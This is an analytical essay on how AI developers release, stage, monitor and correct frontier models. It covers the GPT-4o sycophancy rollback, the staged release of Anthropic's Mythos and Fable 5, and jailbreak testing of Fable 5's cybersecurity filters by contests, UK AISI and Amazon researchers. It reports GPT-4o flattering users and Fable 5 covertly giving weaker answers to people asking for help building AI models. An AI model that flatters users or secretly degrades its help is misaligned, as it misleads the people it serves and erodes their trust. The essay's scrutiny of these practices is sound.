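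OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

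The system prompt may also have been part of the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A release review should therefore test the model together with the system prompt it will use, because either can look fine when tested alone.

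### What more time would have changed

Another week of the same tests would almost certainly have led OpenAI to the same decision. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy, so running them more times would not have revealed it. More users in the trial would have made the company more confident that people liked the model. This problem is different from the short access windows that outside testers complain about, and a window of 20 working days would not have solved it.

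Extra time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to follow up the testers' unease. Someone could have read the conversations that bothered the testers and noticed that the model kept agreeing with people. A tester could then have written a few hundred prompts in which a user describes a bad plan or an unfair grievance, run them on the old and new versions, and counted how often each one agreed. This would have taken perhaps two days, and the people at the launch meeting would have had a number to weigh against the results of the user trial.

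It is easy to be too hard on OpenAI here. Expert testers probably feel that something is off about many updates that turn out fine, since any change of tone is strange to people who know the old one well. OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens. If every such remark could stop a launch, the company would hardly release anything, and it would delay useful fixes along with bad updates.

Under a sensible rule, a tester's objection would delay a launch for a short, fixed time. The tester gives examples, someone turns them into a test, and the company holds the launch until the result is in. If the person in charge wants to go ahead without a result, they write down why. Each serious doubt delays the launch by a few days, and the company can use the resulting record to learn whose hunches tend to be right.

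The main difference between this decision and the later one on Astra is how OpenAI handled uncertainty. It launched GPT-4o because it could not prove that there was a problem, but paused Astra because it could not rule out a danger. Some difference is reasonable, because a company can roll back a flattering chatbot but can't undo a successful attack on a hospital. But a reversible fault can still do a lot of damage in four days when hundreds of millions of people use the product, some of them for advice about their mental health.

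### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability, personality or other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was expert judgement or indirect measures and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its other tests and trials, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the changes to be minor, and the release notes had left out too much.

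There is good evidence that testing has improved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's significant advances. That October, OpenAI published an addendum that compared ChatGPT's default model of 15 August with the version launched on 3 October and reported on new tests, including one for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

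The same addendum partly fulfils the promise about communication. It gives before-and-after results for an incremental update, which GPT-4o users didn't get in April. But it came out after the new version was in use, so it didn't warn anyone in advance. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also covers ordinary behaviour. It reports that the model answers harmful requests more safely, with fewer unnecessary refusals, and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18.

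The most important promise is the hardest to check, because system cards describe models that launched. If OpenAI stopped a launch because of a model's personality, the public might never know. The best evidence that a model's behavior can hold up its wider use is the set of alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also includes alignment testing in its approach to internal deployment. But those tests are mostly about whether an agent respects its limits, and a model could pass them and still flatter users. Outsiders also can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives to expert testers' views. It promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so skipping the phase for a particular model wouldn't necessarily break the promise.

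Having a test doesn't guarantee that a fault will stay rare, either. OpenAI had its emotional reliance test by October 2025, but in real use GPT-5.4, released the following March, encouraged such reliance about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2. The rate was still low, and perhaps nobody would have blocked a launch over it. But a developer can only use a behaviour test to block a launch if it has decided beforehand what result would be unacceptable, as OpenAI does for its tests of dangerous capabilities.

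### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A launch committee may also hear that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, its 2025 framework lets it lower the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledge it. It must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence of that.

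Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework, with some praising OpenAI for publishing it. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new clause lets OpenAI copy rivals only under certain conditions, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic's policy instead sets out when rivals' circumstances oblige the company to be more careful. These conditions mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there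 is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this".

Neither promise covers a close race in which one company has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was also conditional. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

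The case for these clauses is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model has the weakest protection. If a capable model with weak protection is already freely available, strict filters on another may inconvenience many honest users while barely slowing the attacker. The clauses also address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. The company acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Publishing the conditions under which a company would relax its rules is also better than promising never to relax them and then breaking the promise under pressure.

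Critics object that the least careful company ends up setting the standard. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and three developers score 8. A fourth releases an equally capable model that scores 2. Each of the others could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that its own change adds little risk, because attackers already have a weaker target. But if all three do this, there are four poorly protected models, and fixing the fourth developer's model no longer solves the problem. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

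Companies also have little reliable information about each other. A rival's filters may look weak from outside while its staff catch most abusers through monitoring, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to assume that its competitors' safeguards are weak. Anthropic has a partial check on this. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies a launch by comparing itself with rivals, its risk report must explain the comparison and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. OpenAI's clause does not require board approval, although the board could reverse the decision.

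The argument from competition is much weaker for accidents. A rival's unsafe chatbot may reduce what OpenAI's misuse filters can achieve, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test and into another company's servers. These accident risks add up across developers. If five companies each run an agent with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them will, and a sixth company with the same risk adds nearly one percentage point.

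## Releasing in stages

A developer that has doubts about a model can give a few people access first, then widen access as the developer learns more. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Each step is a smaller decision than a full launch, and a mistake affects fewer people.

Software companies have long released ordinary products in stages. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes how they apply the same methods to AI. In a shadow deployment, the new model answers live requests and the team logs its answers, but users see only the old model's. This is similar to deployment simulation, but it uses current requests instead of last month's. In a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new model while the team compares its quality, speed and cost with the old one's.

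Other stages depend on who the users are, or on what the developer lets them do.

| Form | Who sees the answers | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Only the developer | Faults in replies to current requests | How people react to the model |
| Small share of traffic | A random sample of users | Common faults and complaints | Rare faults and slow effects |
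| Invited testers | Volunteers or experts | Odd behaviour that no metric covers | Ordinary use |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer trusts | Faults and benefits in demanding work | Attacks by hostile users |
| General release with extra safeguards | Everyone | Jailbreaks, false alarms and new uses | What people would do without the safeguards |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Uses and modifications nobody planned | Most private use, which the developer can't see |

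A stage is worth the delay only if the developer measures something, decides beforehand what result would stop the rollout, and leaves enough time to act on it. Suppose a product sends 100 million replies a day, and 1% of them come from a new model. If the old model shows some fault in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a new model with the same rate would show it about 100 times a day. The daily count would rarely exceed 130 by chance, so the team could agree to stop at 150. A model with twice the old rate would reach that limit on the first day. But a fault that occurs once in 10 million replies would appear about once every ten days, so a week-long canary release could easily miss it.

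OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a loosely staged rollout, but it reached everyone before the company knew that the model was too flattering. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million people would have had the flattering version instead of 500 million.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is the best-known early case of a language model released in stages for safety. It wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it therefore released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model (1.5 billion) in November.

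In those nearly nine months, OpenAI and its research partners found that people considered the model's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company thought too low for the detector to be relied on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That was useful research, but OpenAI didn't fully control the timetable. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

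### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is a harder test of releasing in stages, because the danger was much better established. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Before letting its own staff use the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems.

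On 7 April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Its scaling policy did not require this restriction. The partners agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and the more routine search for flaws. It blocked none of these, because defenders sometimes need to do the same things as attackers.

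| Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | 63 | The public gets Fable 5, and partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 66 | Anthropic suspends both models after a US export control order |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| 7 August | 122 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filters |
| 1 September | 147 | Fable 5.1 lets the public look for software flaws, but not develop exploits |

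Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. For cybersecurity, a probe reads Fable 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity blocks, stayed with the Glasswing partners.

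### What Anthropic learned in between

In nine weeks with partners, Anthropic could learn how useful the model was to defenders, but it could hardly test the filters that would protect the public. The partners were trusted organisations that Anthropic wasn't blocking, so they had nothing to get around, and Anthropic had to find other people to attack the filters.

Anthropic ran a public contest that drew about 100,000 attempts to get past the cybersecurity filters, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once, and only two attempts succeeded on a single task. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8. These are good results, but the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar filters, not Fable 5, and they couldn't automate their attacks or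 rewind a conversation after a block.

UK AISI tested the final filters and had more success. Within a few hours, its staff could get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, though they couldn't reliably complete a long one. Anthropic had expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic launched the model while AISI was still testing, before it knew how close the institute was to a complete attack.

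Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June suspension. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. That is a good argument about severity, but the finding reached the government and prompted it to act within three days of launch.

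The partners had also spent those weeks with Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was a new model, and what Anthropic had learned from Mythos Preview applied to it better in some areas than in others. AISI found the two models similar at hacking. In biology, however, Anthropic had judged in April that the risk from new kinds of weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. In June, it still placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for such weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" and added broad biology filters to Fable 5. A developer that changes the model between stages needs to repeat the tests behind its earlier judgement.

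### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic chose broad filters over precise ones so it could launch sooner. In its early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the older model. The rate of fallbacks varies widely between users, though. A novelist might never trigger a filter, while a biology student could trigger one every day.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. People who asked about their lab results or homework could get an answer from Opus, a weaker model, instead. An update on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus by about 85%, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted. Anthropic says that waiting for better filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

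I find that trade reasonable for most users. Users whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got roughly what they would have had if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, and everyone else got the better model. Businesses had a stronger complaint, because Anthropic began keeping their data from all models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks.

A hidden restriction was harder to defend. When someone asked for help building a frontier AI model, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding the restriction also made the release less useful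 as a test, because users who didn't know about it couldn't report when it was triggered by mistake.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for software flaws. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Requests to develop exploits still go to an older model. Anthropic had therefore staged the release by ability as well as by user group, and the public waited 147 days for an ability that partners had from the start.

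### Whether defenders used the time

The main public argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders needed time to fix software before attackers had a similar tool. The time they needed depends partly on how far ahead the model really was.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's public launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and concluded that the jump in ability to exploit flaws was real, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Glasswing partners had reported many more flaws but had also spent much more on looking for them.

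Anthropic's tests fit that conclusion. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The scores were much closer, at 83.1% and 78.1%, when the task was to reproduce a known flaw from a description. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found the largest improvement in attacks with many steps. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies.

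Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, were slow to repair their software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that the projects had patched, according to a notice from its website quoted by Openwall (2026). That is 6% after 45 days. At that pace, patching the other 1,499 would have taken almost two more years, even if Anthropic had reported no more.

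Anthropic's dashboard has since listed 1,862 findings reported to maintainers, plus 3,225 that the company reported to them directly. Anthropic records these flaws in a public ledger, which the security firm VulnCheck has followed. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed, across 113 software projects.

Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on the dashboard, and confirmed 94% of those. VulnCheck doubts an earlier version of that rate, partly because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Of five flaws reported in the widely used program curl, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered several totals on 2 November after finding many duplicates. If many of the remaining reports are also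 wrong, maintainers have fewer flaws to fix than the backlog suggests, but they still have to check each report.

The ledger also leaves out much of what large companies did with their own products. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Many open-source projects lack the paid security teams that those companies have, and the Cloud Security Alliance argues that the gap between finding and fixing flaws has become a risk to the whole system.

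So the 63 days probably helped big suppliers a good deal and open-source maintainers much less. Anthropic also had time to build its filters, and it doubled the staff working on them in the last month. Its stated condition for a general release was that its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It had set no target for repairs, so the size of the backlog could not delay the launch.

Defenders kept their head start after Fable 5 launched, because the filters blocked public access to most of the hacking ability. It would last until a rival offered something similar. Epoch estimated that the industry trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level at exploiting flaws around November. OpenAI released Astra less than five months after Mythos Preview, though it too limited access to the most dangerous abilities.

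A longer wait would have brought more patches, but slowly. Anthropic says human review of the findings limits how fast it can report them, and VulnCheck says open-source maintainers and companies' security response teams are already struggling with the volume. Funding those maintainers and teams, or including a tested patch with every report, might have protected more software than another two months of restricted access. A future programme of this kind should set a goal for repairs before it starts, such as a fix for 80% of the confirmed critical flaws in the most widely used projects, and check progress every week.

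### Who gets to go first

Access to Glasswing was unequal by design. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes access as limited to a few major technology companies. There is a good case for starting with them, since one fix to a popular operating system protects everyone who installs it. The case is weaker for software that a hospital or regional bank wrote for itself, because no supplier will patch it and its owner couldn't use the model to look for flaws.

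Anthropic said it chose organisations that maintain important software infrastructure. Far more organisations fit that description than got access, and the company published no criteria for choosing among them. When it launched Mythos 5, it promised a programme through which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner". In September, it was taking applications to its Cyber Verification Program, which was to include Mythos models soon. Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations.

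Without published criteria, it is hard to judge a disputed choice of partner. Siddiqui (2026), in *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly*, cites reports that the June suspension arose from US concern about one partner, SK Telecom of South Korea, and its alleged ties to China. Anthropic mentions only the jailbreak in its account. If it had published its criteria, outsiders could at least have checked whether SK Telecom met them. Governments now influence these choices too, which gives excluded organisations more reason to ask for written criteria.

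A developer may be justified in keeping its partners' names or systems secret, since a list of organisations with a powerful hacking tool is useful to thieves. But it can still publish its criteria for choosing them. It could say, for instance, how many people must depend on an applicant's software, what security the applicant must have, and how long a decision will take.

Once another company has released an equally capable model with weak filters, a developer will find it harder to justify keeping smaller defenders out. It should decide beforehand how it would respond. Giving more defenders access would be better than dropping the filters for everyone.

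### Why open weights are different

Anthropic could make all of its adjustments because it runs the models on its own servers. When the export control order arrived on 12 June, the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. It later added a filter, relaxed another and restored access, without users having to install anything.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share them, and the developer can delete only its own copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. It also can't see what most users are doing, so it may never learn that someone used the model in an attack.

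The safeguards are also easier to remove. Fable 5's second-stage filter is a separate program, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave such a program out. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing. A review of open weights should test the model with its refusals trained away and with good tools attached, because some users will build that version. It should also leave a margin for later gains in capability, since people may spend years finding better ways to use the same weights.

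Staging can still help before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can offer the model through its own servers for a few months, fix the common faults, and then decide whether to release the weights. It can also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Neither method fully shows what people could do with the large model's weights, because hosted users can't modify the model freely and a small model may lack the dangerous abilities of a large one.

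Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company. A business that has a working version can also keep it for as long as it likes. These benefits may well justify publishing the weights of a model with no serious potential for harm. But if the review has left open whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer should keep the weights private until it has an answer, because it cannot withdraw them once they are published.

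## Watching, withdrawing and re-testing after release

As long as a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can correct it after launch. That only helps if someone notices the fault and the developer has a response ready. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a four-stage scheme from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, a developer decides which events will trigger a response, who can order one, and what customers will use if the model becomes unavailable.

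O'Brien and colleagues expected some dangers to appear only when a model interacted with real users and other systems. They also expected models to become more dangerous after release without anyone retraining them. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes start to work, and somebody soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

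### Collecting signals

Developers learn about problems from user reports, bug bounties, investigations of misuse and automated review of traffic. Automated review covers far more conversations than people could read, and it lets developers check the fault rates they predicted before launch. But it mostly finds the kinds of fault it was built to detect. It also produces false alarms, and staff who see too many start to ignore them.

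Users can report faults that nobody thought to look for, but their reports are often vague. In early March 2026, some users began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
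| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Many of its staff used a different build from the public one. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions even when staff tested public builds.

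Some users had records to support their impression that the product had declined. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in that audit, but the symptoms match closely. A developer should make it easy for users to send in records like these, because a file that shows the fault is far more useful than a complaint without one.

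Bug bounties invite outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them to the developer. Without a clear channel, outsiders may report a finding to someone else first. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 on 12 June because of a jailbreak, but its letter gave no details of the jailbreak, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company has since opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

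Misuse investigators look for patterns across many requests and accounts. They can find a stolen password or an organised campaign that no single conversation would reveal, but only if the developer has kept the conversations.

### Judging severity

In June, the industry had no agreed way to say how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, developed with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four scores:

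- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique

If a jailbreak scores zero for going beyond existing tools, it is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the four scores set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

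Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. One that did so today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it incorporates Anthropic's argument from its dispute with the government that other models could do the same thing. The Amazon researchers' finding would presumably score zero or close to it. But a minor bypass can lead to a more serious one, as it did in AISI's tests of Fable 5's filters. A developer should therefore record even a CJS-0 finding and check whether anyone can extend it.

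The scale also doesn't cover faults such as flattery or poor advice. For those, a developer needs to estimate how often the fault occurs, how many people encounter it and how badly it could hurt them.

### Choosing a response

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction a developer can make: restricting particular users, limiting how much anyone can use the model, removing features or filtering its output, forbidding some uses, and shutting the model down. Developers can combine these, for example by keeping hospitals connected while cutting off everyone else. In practice, developers also change the system prompt or return to an earlier version.

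| Response | Speed | What it can break for users |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o | Unrelated answers may get worse |
| Restrict an account | Immediate, if automatic | Honest users can lose access by mistake |
| Limit the number of requests | Hours | Long agent tasks may stop halfway |
| Tighten a filter | Under three weeks for Fable 5's new classifier | More harmless requests get blocked |
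| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Improvements disappear, and products tuned to the new version may fail |
| Withdraw the model | The same day for Fable 5 | Anything that depends on it stops or has to use another model |

The times for account restrictions and request limits are estimates, and the others come from single cases. Still, most of these responses are quick compared with finding the cause. Anthropic reverted the instruction to write less as soon as a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. Confirming the cause of the reasoning bug took more than a week.

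A quick fix can also cause a new fault. Anthropic added the instruction to Claude Code's system prompt because its newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem. Similarly, Fable 5's new classifier blocked the reported jailbreak but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

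Withdrawal is the most disruptive response. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. They worry that companies will be more reluctant to withdraw a model once customers have built on it. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days when access to it stopped in June, but Anthropic described it as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce between the company and the administration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

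The interruption lasted 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to another model, though not necessarily one that could do the same work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on fallbacks before they are needed and writing them into contracts. A hospital might fall back on an older model, ordinary software or its own staff.

Better preparation, such as a way to check customers' nationality, might also have narrowed the withdrawal. Anthropic got government approval on 26 June to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, five days before the public got Fable 5 back. If a developer already knows which customers run critical services, it can often keep them connected while it investigates.

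Someone also needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. For an AI company, it seems better to let the staff on duty pause a rollout or return to the previous version than to let any employee shut down a popular model. Letting any employee do that would probably cause some needless outages, and a mistaken pause or rollback does less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

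### Recording and re-testing

After responding to a problem, the developer needs to test whether the fix works and what else it changed. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and considered them extraordinarily strong. This is useful outside evidence, but it was reported by the company whose safeguards CAISI tested.

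The record should give the date of each change, the version it affected, the reason for it and the tests that followed. When a developer makes several changes within a few weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, a complete record is the quickest way to work out which one caused a complaint. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to its system prompt, have more staff use the exact public build, and introduce riskier changes gradually. The law also requires reports of some incidents.

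### What monitoring costs in privacy

A developer that looks at requests one at a time can miss an attack. For example, someone may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The rule took effect with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and by November it covered six models, all from the Fable and Mythos families.

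Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected businesses with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or answers. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the consultancy Forrester's advice to its clients, warned that the rule overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. They could stay on older models, but without access to the best one.

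Keeping another copy of customers' conversations for 30 days creates a privacy risk even if nobody at Anthropic behaves badly, because a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. The prompts may contain a bank's unpublished results or a law firm's privileged advice. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

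Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found this difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company designed with more than 100 of them. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can get temporary zero retention on the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

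OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting the company's staff read them. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

These designs suit a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password. They offer less protection if the customer itself is the attacker, because it then controls the evidence and, in Anthropic's version, receives the warning. OpenAI can still act on the signal it receives, and Anthropic still filters requests as they arrive and can withdraw the zero-retention option after misuse. Eligibility checks are also important, because a large regulated bank is much less likely to be a front for hackers than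 an unknown company.

Even the full 30 days may be too short for a slow investigation. Anthropic identified one of its own security incidents about seven months after it happened, and only because it still had the test records. If the same thing had happened in a customer's account, the company would normally have deleted the evidence long before then. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators, but it would also put about twelve times as much confidential data at risk. For most customers, 30 days seems a defensible compromise as long as the company keeps records of flagged cases for longer.

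### Why a system card goes out of date

When people use a language model, they use several pieces of software together, and the developer can change any of them after publishing the system card.

A developer can change a model's weights without changing its name, by training the model further or replacing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat over 19 months. A host may also store the weights with less numerical precision to save money, which can affect the answers.

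**System prompt.** A couple of sentences about length made Claude Code worse at programming.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in July and its biology filters in August. The company warns that its classifiers may change again as it learns from real use.

A service may route a request to a different model from the one the user chose. Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development worked this way, and Anthropic had disclosed it only in a 319-page safety document, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. A service can also misroute requests by accident, as in 2025, when an error at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

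**Tools and reasoning limits.** A new tool can let a model do things that nobody tested, and reducing how much it can reason can make it less capable.

A system card describes one combination of these parts. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters in July, the weights stayed the same, but the refusal rates in the June card no longer described what users got. Anthropic announced that change. When a developer doesn't announce a change, users may not know that there is anything to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it affects behaviour and the provider hasn't publicly tied it to a named version and a date.

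### Whether outsiders can match a model to its tests

Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine companies disclose about the models they serve: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, model retirement and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, and Meta lowest with 8.

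The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of how to choose a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that allow outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot | 1, in part |
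| A way to match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

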